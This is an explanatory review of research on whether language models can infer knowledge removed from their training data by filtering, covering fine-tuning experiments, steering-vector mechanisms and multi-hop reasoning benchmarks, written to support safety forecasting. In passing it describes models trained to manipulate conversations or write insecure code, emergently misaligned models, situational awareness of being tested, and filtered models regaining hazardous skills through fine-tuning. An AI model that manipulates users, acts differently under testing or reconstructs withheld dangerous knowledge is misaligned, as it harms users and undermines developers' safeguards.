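# Forecasting when language models become able to infer what was left out of their training data

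## What does it mean for a model to infer something from scattered training data?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of text. Most of what it can do comes from that collection. A developer who does not want a model to have some ability, such as giving useful advice on making a virus more infectious, can therefore try to delete the relevant text before training, which is called data filtering. But hints can remain in thousands of other documents, each harmless by itself, and a model may put them together. A developer who relies on filtering would like to know in advance at what size, or after how much training, a model will be able to piece together the deleted knowledge.

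### How a language model learns

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually follows would get a slightly higher probability next time. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Small research models have millions of parameters, and the largest commercial models have trillions.

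Loss is the model's average error at predicting tokens. The error on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss is the average over many tokens, in units called nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers can also compute the loss on one kind of text, such as medical articles, and much of the work on filtering depends on this.

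Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of text needs about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that trend. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the loss that can still be removed. Developers fit the curve on small models and use it to predict a large model's loss before training it. But the curve describes an average over all kinds of text, and a particular ability may depend on a tiny share of the tokens.

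Pre-training is the long initial training run on general text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) places the removal of dangerous knowledge before this run, when the data is collected and cleaned. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a chosen set of examples that adapts the model to some purpose. Experimenters often use fine-tuning because it lets them give a model a controlled set of clues without paying for a whole pre-training run.

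### Reasoning that nobody writes down

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. When the model answers a question, it has two sources of information, its parameters and the text in its context window (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far). Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Those steps are in the context window, where the model can build on them and a person can read them.

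A model makes an implicit inference when it reaches a conclusion that no single training document states, without writing out any reasoning. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window.

Evans's main example is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" The answer is Camilo José Cela. A model that writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989" and then looks for the 1989 laureate is reasoning in context. If it gives the name at once, it has presumably joined two separately learned facts internally, since hardly any document would mention the singer and the novelist together. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model has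 reasoned or memorized, so they look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to be written out anywhere. Chaining known facts in this way is deductive and is usually called latent multi-hop reasoning, with one "hop" for each fact.

Inductive implicit inference starts from many partial clues and ends at one hidden fact or rule. No clue settles the matter. Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, give it a formal definition. Start with a hidden value $z$. One process generates training documents from it,

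$$d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z),$$

and a second process generates test questions, $Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$. The questions differ in form from the documents, and no document appears in the prompt at test time. The experimenters design the questions so that a model can do well on them only if it has extracted $z$ from the documents. In their best-known case $z$ was the identity of an unnamed city and the documents gave only its distances from other cities.

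*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds abductive inference, in which a model uses facts stated in earlier training text to explain examples it is given later. The inductive and deductive kinds matter most for filtering, and they probably do not happen in the same place.

The model has to give the Nobel Prize answer in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers to produce the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so the model must recover the year 1989 early enough for later layers to use it. In some inductive cases, by contrast, Evans says part of the reasoning happens during training. A model trained to predict thousands of distances may do best by storing one fact that accounts for all of them.

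Treutlein and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, could infer the hidden value from documents in its prompt. They gave it up to 200 of the documents they had used for fine-tuning and allowed no written reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned version on all five of their tasks and essentially failed on three. A model that cannot extract the value from documents in its prompt is unlikely to extract it from memorized ones in a single pass, so the fine-tuned version probably learned the value during fine-tuning. I would not call this evidence decisive, and neither do they. Fine-tuning used far more examples, as many as 32,000 in one task, and they did not try to optimize the prompted version, although going from 10 documents to 200 barely improved its results.

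If this is right, induction and chaining need not improve together. Induction should depend on how many clues the training data contain and how well training compresses them, whereas chaining should depend on how firmly the model has stored each fact and how much calculation fits into one pass. Larger models with more training text tend to gain on all of these, but they may improve at different rates, so a smooth trend in one kind of inference is weak evidence about the other.

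### Why this threatens data filtering

A data filter is applied to each piece of text separately. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It first checked each document against a list of keywords and kept those containing fewer than two of the terms, nearly 92% of the pre-training set, without further review. Depending on the version, it then either removed all the remaining documents or passed them to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which removed any that scored above a cut-off.

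In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter more finely, using a classifier that marks individual tokens so that a mostly harmless page can stay while a few phrases in it are filtered out. They tried replacing marked tokens with a placeholder, and they also tried leaving the tokens in the text but excluding them from the loss, so that the model is never trained to predict them. The second method keeps the surrounding text coherent, but they point out that a model that still processes the tokens may form some internal representation of what they mean.

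A classifier that filters training data evaluates each document or phrase by its own content, but whether a fact can be inferred depends on the whole collection. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact about pathogens but leaves implicit evidence for it in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Those protocols are ordinary, useful science, so a cut-off strict enough to remove everything that bears on the hazardous fact would also remove a good deal of the biology the developer wanted the model to learn.

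The question is practical. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed cyber-related data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored lower than an unfiltered version on the company's hacking test but higher than its predecessor.

### Three routes to filter failure

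Filter failure is the point at which a model trained on filtered data reaches a stated level of the ability the filter was meant to prevent. A model can reach that level in three ways, which require different tests.

A model may learn an ability that was filtered out of its training data by inferring it from the data that remains. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) report that chess models trained only on games without checks still ranked the legal replies to a check nearly as well as models trained on ordinary games. Inference is harder to isolate outside such controlled settings, because filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from the occasional French sentence quoted in them, so it didn't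 have to infer anything hidden. A developer who sees a filtered model improve often can't tell whether it learned from missed text or by inference. The developer may not need to know this to predict when filtering will fail, but the remedies differ, because a better classifier would catch the missed text but not the hints that allow inference.

A model may also lack the ability at release but regain it with little training once relevant data return. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it on the missing subject. The important quantity is how much training this takes, which Marosi and Antal measure as the number of training tokens the filtered model needs to reach a set level, relative to the number a fresh model of the same size needs. A model can score low on every test of the subject before fine-tuning and still need only a short training run to learn it.

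Finally, a model can get the information while it is in use, from the prompt, a search tool or its own chain of thought. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. They add that a person who can find the right document with a search tool may not need the model much. Chain of thought is harder to classify because a model can write out several harmless facts and derive the withheld one from them without outside help, but this is still reasoning in context.

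Moonshot's hacking test shows why it matters to separate what a model absorbed in training from what it works out during a test. The model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Moonshot had deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, and a single score cannot show how much of the remaining performance came from each source.

### What a forecast has to predict

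Predicting the first of these routes, learning from the remaining data, takes three choices.

The level that counts as failure should be higher than a model can score without knowing any biology. The public test that O'Brien and colleagues used has four options per question, so blind guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, enough to meet a 45% threshold. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even then, the test covers factual knowledge, and building a weapon takes more than that.

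Researchers also have to choose a measure of a model's general progress. Training compute is an obvious but imperfect measure, because a better training recipe can produce a better model with the same compute. Marosi and Antal use background loss, the loss on text unrelated to the withheld skill. Two models with equal background loss have made similar progress on everything else, so a gap between them on the withheld skill is easier to attribute to the filter.

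The hardest choice is what to measure on the small models, because the final test may be useless at that size. Rathi and Radford, who withheld medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, found that their smaller models, even those trained on unfiltered data, were too weak for medical exam questions to give any signal. They used loss on medical text instead. Another option is the logit of the probability $p$ that a model gives to the right answer, $\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$. If $p$ rises from 0.1% to 1%, the logit rises from about −6.9 to −4.6, while the model still gets nearly every question wrong.

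An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so the smaller models' scores show no sign of it. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues sets a stricter condition, that such abilities are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. An ability could easily meet the looser definition but not the stricter one if a finer measurement changes as models grow while their scores stay flat. Any early warning would have to come from such a measurement.

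The problem can now take an exact form. Let $a(C)$ be a filtered model's score on the withheld ability after training compute $C$, when it answers at once, with no relevant text in the prompt, no tools and no fine-tuning on the subject. Fix a failure level $a^*$ in advance. The failure point is

$$C^* = \min\{C : a(C) \geq a^*\}$$

for models built with the same recipe and the same filter. A forecaster has models only up to some smaller compute $C_0$, filtered and unfiltered, and may measure anything about them: loss on the withheld subject, background loss, the logit of the right answer. From those measurements the forecaster must estimate $C^*$, with a margin of error, before anyone trains a model that large. The ratio $C^*/C_0$ is the amount of warning.

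## What have experiments shown models can infer this way?

Most of the evidence that models can infer a hidden fact from scattered clues comes from fine-tuning them on clues that researchers wrote. The founding study, *Connecting the Dots* by Treutlein and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 on five tasks, each with a different kind of hidden value $z$.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training document contains | Documents |
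|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real cities behind five code names | The distance or compass direction between a code name and a known city | 25,225 |
| Functions | 19 simple arithmetic functions with random names | The output of a function, or of a combination of functions, for one input | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five functions are in use | Three inputs and outputs of one unnamed function | 6,000 |
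| Coins | The bias of each of four coins | The result of one flip | 6,000 |
| Parity | The values (0 or 1) of eight variables | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

### The hidden cities

The code names, such as "City 50337", stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each one, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify the hidden city from a nearby town. They wrote five versions of a distance question and five of a compass question for every pair. About half of the documents therefore gave directions, though people usually describe the data as distances only. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, so that the model could not match the figures to ones it had memorized.

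After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time without being given options, averaged over ten training runs. The baseline is the probability of the same answer when the prompt may contain any of the five code names, so a model that answers "Paris" to everything would not beat it. A model that knew the five cities but not which code name belonged to which would score 20%, and the baseline cannot average more than that. The models also gave 57% probability to the right local food in a five-way choice where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, a question that requires them to infer from the city what people eat there.

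The task was easier than a realistic one in two ways. Every document began with an instruction that the model worked for a GPS company that gives real cities code numbers, so the model did not have to infer that "City 50337" was a city. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. A model's prior can therefore outweigh the evidence in its training data, and a model might infer a familiar fact instead of the obscure one that is true.

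### Functions and parities

In the function task, the model saw inputs and outputs, and the researchers then asked it to write the function as a line of Python code. It did this correctly for most of the simple functions, and it could also work backwards from an output to an input. It handled arbitrary functions such as $x + 883$, so it did not need to have seen the exact function before. But the results were erratic. The model defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x + 5$, often answering $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead.

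The model was also poor at building on what it had inferred. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs. It achieved even this only after the researchers had trained it on such combinations of other functions. A dangerous skill that depends on several inferred facts would require much more combining of inferences than any of the tasks did.

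A name like "City 50337" gives the model a label to associate with what it learns, but a filtered training set would have no such label for the missing fact. The mixture task therefore left out names. GPT-3.5 performed poorly in absolute terms but still identified the two functions in use, and how many there were, more often than the baselines.

Parity is hard for a different reason. Changing any one variable changes whether the sum is odd or even, so a sum of several unknown variables carries no information about any one of them, and a learner has to combine many sums. A few documents were easier because a variable could occur twice in a sum and cancel out. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave 80% probability to the correct values, against 50% for guessing. With 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead, it could not predict new sums or state the values. On the city questions, prompting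 the newer GPT-4o worked better than prompting GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuning.

### Counting coin flips

The coin task shows most clearly that models combine evidence from many documents. Each document reported one flip of one coin. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. For half of the models, the biased coins landed on their favoured side with probability 0.7, and for the other half the probability was 0.8. The researchers then asked each model which figure was right.

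One flip is very weak evidence on this question. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 70% or an 80% chance of heads. After one head, the probability that it is the 80% coin rises from 50% to $0.8/(0.7+0.8)$, or about 53%. After $n$ flips, the number of heads averages $0.7n$ for one coin and $0.8n$ for the other, with standard deviations of

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times n} \approx 0.458\sqrt{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times n} = 0.4\sqrt{n}.$$

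The best rule is to set a cut-off between the two averages and choose the 80% coin if the number of heads reaches it. To be right 90% of the time with either coin, the cut-off must lie 1.28 standard deviations from both averages, so the gap between them has to satisfy

$$0.1n = 1.28\,(0.458 + 0.4)\sqrt{n}.$$

This gives $n \approx 121$. Treutlein and colleagues did the exact calculation and got 122 flips, or 200 for 95% confidence. With 122 flips, the two coins average about 85 and 98 heads, and the cut-off between them is 92.

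All the models preferred the answer 0.8, so their plain answers were right only half the time. But those trained on the 0.8 coins gave that answer a higher probability than the others did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. No document contained more than one flip, so accuracy this high requires evidence from over a hundred documents. Few models were tested, but even a true accuracy of 75% would require more than 30 flips by the same formula.

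The models unsurprisingly learned how often each coin landed heads, because a model that predicts flips lowers its loss by matching that frequency. More interestingly, what they learned also affected their answers to a question that never occurred in training. But the effect was imprecise. The models gave heads a probability above 0.9 for a coin whose true figure was 0.8, and GPT-3.5 could not distinguish the biased coins from the fair ones when asked directly.

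### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public parameters. At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Some directions in this vector space correspond to concepts. Adding a vector in one of these directions to $h$, known as steering, pushes the model's output towards the concept.

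The researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a method called LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. They placed the add-on in a single layer and recorded what it contributed at 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of the contributions lay along one line, so fine-tuning had done little more than

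$$h \mapsto h + c\,v,$$

where the direction $v$ stays the same from token to token and only the amount $c$ varies. They then took the add-on away and added $v$ alone to the original model. This also produced the inferred answers, though less reliably. Finally, they trained a steering vector from scratch with nothing else adjustable, and it did as well as LoRA or better on cities, functions and a task about risky choices. For cities and functions they added it only at the code name.

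This suggests a plausible explanation of the city task. Before fine-tuning, the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo that is connected to its location, country and food, while the code name activates nothing in particular. A training example about the distance to Sydney changes $v$ slightly, in a direction that would have improved that one prediction. Many places are the right distance from Sydney, but only Tokyo is the right distance from all of the known cities. Over thousands of examples, the changes towards Tokyo add up and the others mostly cancel. The code name ends up with roughly the same effect as the word "Tokyo", so the model can answer questions about it with abilities it acquired in pre-training.

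Wang and colleagues found that $v$ bore very little resemblance to the difference between the activations for the code name and the real name, as it would if it simply turned one into the other. Repeated training runs also gave different vectors. In the task where Gemma learned to make safe choices, the words closest to $v$ included "cautious" and "lowering", but the words closest to the Tokyo vector made no sense. For cities and functions, fine-tuning worked only when the add-on was in a single layer at a suitable depth. With add-ons in all layers, Gemma learned the training task but almost never inferred the hidden value, probably because it overfitted. OpenAI has not published how it fine-tunes its models, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-3.5 worked the same way.

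On this account, the training procedure searches for a change that improves all the predictions together, and the search ends near a concept the model already has. The finished model never considers a set of distances and concludes that the city must be Tokyo, so "reasoning" overstates what it does. But the process still produces a conclusion that no document states, which is what matters to a developer who relies on a filter.

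The mechanism suggests a limit, because in these experiments the model learned a new name for something it had read about many times. A thorough filter might remove every document that describes a concept, leaving no ready-made representation for the search to find. The example of $x + 883$ suggests that a model can sometimes assemble the target from parts it knows, but adding a large number is very different from an unfamiliar laboratory technique.

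The same kind of learning can produce false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five open models the cities where invented people lived and, for a fifth of those people, the language they spoke. The models then had to supply the language for the rest. When the pairings were real, such as Paris and French, the models ranked the right language first or very nearly first among the candidates. They also tended to extend arbitrary pairings, such as a sport with a kind of music, to new people, though less reliably. As few as four examples per pairing could be enough.

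Huang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model. Among all the matrices that fit the training data, training favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is roughly the one with the fewest independent patterns. One pattern shared by everyone who lives in Paris gives a smaller norm than a separate pattern for each person. A model trained on the fact that some of them speak a certain language will therefore infer that the others speak it too, whether or not the city and the language are really linked. A filtered model may answer confidently on the withheld subject and still be wrong, so a test of filter failure has to check that the answers are true.

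### Models that describe their own behaviour

The hidden value can also be one of the model's own tendencies. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to take risky options in financial decisions, using data that never mentioned risk. According to Evans's summary, the model then described itself as "risk-loving".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect in open models and tested two other behaviours from the same work: writing insecure code, and manipulating a conversation so that the other person says a secret word. They used the smallest possible LoRA add-on in a single layer. The models then described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code, and identified the secret word in 66% and 56% of answers for the two words tested. A single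 steering vector did about as well. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and using either one on the other's questions gave correct descriptions at most 22% of the time.

So these models do not seem to have a general ability to observe themselves. If training pushes a model's activations towards "risk", that would change both the gambles it takes and the word it chooses when asked about its preferences. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful after fine-tuning on data that made it broadly harmful, and as less harmful after further fine-tuning on data that reversed the change.

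Models describe their own behaviour much less accurately when they haven't just been trained to behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Across nine tests, the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge about AI systems.

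### Matching examples to stored facts

*Out-of-Context Abduction* tested abductive inference by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

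GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German, up from an already high 49% with no examples. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o directly on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A version that had earlier read the description of Axolotl needed four rounds to reach the level that an ordinary version reached after seven. Reading a description of a behaviour can therefore make that behaviour easier to train later, which matters for filters that remove demonstrations of a skill but leave descriptions of it.

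The researchers suggest two explanations. The model might first work out a description ("replies in German") and then recall the name that goes with it. Alternatively, training might have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal space that activating one activates the other. Only the two-step process would let the model answer questions like which chatbot would not have written the replies, but the experiments did not test this.

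### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Treutlein and colleagues did not think 2024 models were likely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. Their results varied with the wording of the questions and from one training run to the next, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Their data were also artificial, since nearly every document was a clue about one of a few hidden values, whereas in pre-training the clues would be a tiny part of a huge and varied collection. They noted that the irrelevant text could make inference harder, but that the greater variety could make it easier.

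Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed networks trained from scratch on documents generated by a fixed set of hidden topics. Such a network can adapt to each document as it reads it, or store the topics in its parameters. Their theory predicts that adaptation becomes possible early, but storage only once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the documents. Small trained networks behaved as predicted. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, learning hidden values from fine-tuning that it could not extract from a prompt, perhaps because it already had the concepts it needed. If the theory carries over to real text, a model would need more data to store a more complicated hidden structure.

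Chaining facts also seems to require a great deal of pre-training. The latest part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of controlled experiments on how models acquire skills, reports that in models with 8 billion parameters, even the simplest latent two-hop reasoning only begins to appear after a trillion tokens.

There is little direct evidence on inductive inference during pre-training. The chess models trained without checks come closest, but chess has fixed rules and a very small vocabulary. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Text spread through a pre-training set can therefore shape a model's behaviour, but these documents described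 the behaviour explicitly, so the models had no hidden fact to infer.

Training only on historical text is a more realistic kind of filter. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They tested it on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it predicted the descriptions less well when the events happened after the cut-off. This checks the cut-off more than it tests inference, because a world war does not follow from the books of 1913 the way a chemical fact might follow from laboratory protocols.

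Their work also shows that such a test would be hard to interpret. Old books often carry modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes, and Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that they had removed them all. An earlier model with a cut-off of 1930 correctly named the US president of 1936, and they attribute this to leaked text. A researcher who saw only the correct answer could have concluded that the model had predicted it.

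## Has the ability grown smoothly from one model to the next?

Newer and larger models usually do better at implicit inference, but few comparisons can show whether the growth was smooth. Researchers would need to give the same test to a series of models that differ only in size or training compute. Most studies compare a handful of models from companies that publish little about how they trained them. There is also much less evidence on induction from many clues than on chaining stored facts.

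### Inferring a hidden fact from many clues

*Connecting the Dots* compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four of its five tasks, leaving out the arithmetic functions because GPT-4 was expensive to fine-tune. Both models had the same training data and the same settings, which the researchers had chosen after trial runs on GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-4 still inferred the hidden values better on all four tasks.

Better learning of the training examples may partly explain GPT-4's advantage on the hidden cities, where its error on new distances was about 180 kilometres, against 280 for GPT-3.5. But on coins, mixtures of functions and parities, the two models predicted new examples of the training task about equally well, and GPT-4 still did better on questions about the hidden value. For instance, GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones and GPT-3.5 could not, although GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at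 choosing between 70% and 80%. A developer who tracked only performance on the training task would have seen little difference between the models in these three cases.

Two models cannot show the shape of a curve, even if the curve is smooth. Suppose that the logit of accuracy $a$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{a(C)}{1-a(C)} = \beta\,(\ln C - \ln C_{50}),$$

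where $\beta$ is the steepness and $C_{50}$ is the compute at which the model gets half the answers right. With two unknowns, the formula can fit any two scores exactly, which leaves no third score to test it. A sudden jump somewhere between the two models would fit just as well.

OpenAI has not disclosed the compute of either model, which makes forecasting even harder. If the first model scored 20% and the second, with ten times the compute, scored 50%, the formula would predict 80% after another tenfold increase. If the second model had a hundred times the compute instead, the formula would predict only 67% after the same tenfold increase. The researchers add that the two models may differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and they suggest a careful study of a single model family.

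In one small test, researchers ran the parity task on two models from Meta's open Llama 3 family, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Even within this family, the larger model was not better at everything. It was better at using the hidden values, for example to work out which of two words a short program would print, but worse at stating them.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) compared more model sizes, but on a task that doesn't require induction. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which replies in German. The models then had to answer as each chatbot without having seen an example of its replies. A single document states everything a model needs to know about a chatbot, so the hard part is turning a stated fact into behaviour.

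They chose this task to help forecast situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. They feared that situational awareness might emerge unexpectedly as models grew, so they looked for a simpler ability that it depends on and that changes smoothly with model size.

Accuracy rose with model size in both families, across five prompts and a second set of tasks. But the scores were low. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached 17% after training on 300 different wordings of each description, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Training on 300 identical copies instead gave at most 6%, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. The best score was 9% in a harder version, where the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, such as by the company that made it, so the model had to combine two documents.

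Part of the size trend may have little to do with inference. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions, and they fell behind only when they had to act on them. They also did worse at the same tasks when the description was in the prompt, so a larger model may score higher partly because it is better at the task itself, such as writing in German. Testing every model with the description in the prompt as well, as Berglund and colleagues did, helps separate skill at the task from inference.

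### Chaining two stored facts

A model can recall two facts and still fail to combine them. In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both of the simpler questions inside them. The gap did not shrink as models grew, because their recall of single facts improved faster than their ability to combine them.

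Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside three sizes of LLaMA-2 and found a possible reason. They used 45,595 prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this one by chaining two facts, a model has to recall first that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then who his mother is.

To test recall, the researchers converted the model's internal vector at the end of the phrase about the singer into next-token probabilities, as if it were the output of the final layer. They checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable than when the prompt mentioned a different song. To test use, they shifted the vector in the direction that made his name more probable. If the model was using his identity, its prediction should have moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder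 is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at the layer where it worked best.

| Step | Chance | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the linking name | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Using it to find the second fact | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Recall improved with model size, but use did not. The averages hide large differences between kinds of question. The researchers sorted their prompts into 52 types, and the number of types in which recall succeeded more than 80% of the time rose from 18 in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. For use, the number fell from 10 to 5. However, the method follows only one possible route through the network, one layer at a time, and doesn't measure how often the final answer is right. Accuracy could therefore have risen even though the second row is flat. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still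 describes the gap between recalling facts and combining them as persistent, and notes that the failures vary by subject and setting.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a much starker failure. They fine-tuned four models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and put the two facts in separate documents. The training data also included solved two-step questions about other invented people. Afterwards the models knew the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer without doing so, all four, including GPT-4o, were at chance. In the two open models, even the loss, which can show progress that accuracy misses, was no lower on the right answers than on answers shuffled between questions.

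The researchers then made one of the two facts real. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in pre-training. It got about 20% of such questions right, and it knew only about 65% of the real facts they depended on. It had done no better than chance when both facts were invented, and Balesni and colleagues do not know why the difference is so large.

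A small model can therefore score zero because of how experimenters taught it the facts, so its score is weak evidence that a larger model will fail too. A filtered model would normally learn both facts in pre-training, so questions about real facts are closer to its situation. But a model may have memorized the answers to those questions.

Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on such questions from *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They counted only questions for which a model knew both facts and couldn't answer from part of the question alone. The gap between answering at once and answering with written steps seemed to narrow in larger models, but many models still scored zero on most kinds of question. Larger models also memorize more text, including text that states the combined answer, so better memory can look like better inference. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorization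 explains much, but not all, of the success on real facts.

### Longer chains in recent models

A test from January 2026 makes memorized answers unlikely by combining facts that people rarely write about together. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 laureate, Roger Martin du Gard. Longer questions add steps, such as finding the day of the month on which a laureate was born. The model has to reply with the answer alone. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions are sound.

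| Model | Release | Two steps | Two steps, as a logit | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | −2.2 | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | −0.8 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 0.4 | 34% |

Longer chains give a model more chances to make a mistake, so performance should decline somewhat from two steps to three. With four steps, every model scored at or near chance.

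Performance rose by 1.4 logits in the 26 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4, then by 1.2 logits in the six months between Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The three models come from three companies, so this is weak evidence of acceleration. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six months after Opus 4, did worse than Opus 4. Release dates are also a poor substitute for training compute, and the companies do not publish the sizes of these models. The newest models tested date from November 2025, so current ones may well do better.

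The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got theirs with prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without it, Opus 4's score on two-step questions fell from 31% to 17%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 46%. Opus 4's drop is 0.8 logits, more than half of its lead over GPT-4. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler. A laboratory that tested a filtered model with only one plain prompt could therefore predict that filtering will fail much later than it actually will.

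Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of two-step questions with more familiar facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%, narrowing the gap from 29 points to 1. One tentative explanation is that Gemini has memorized more facts about obscure prize winners, which would mean that the original gap was partly a difference in knowledge. The new questions also came with different worked examples in the prompt, which may have affected the scores.

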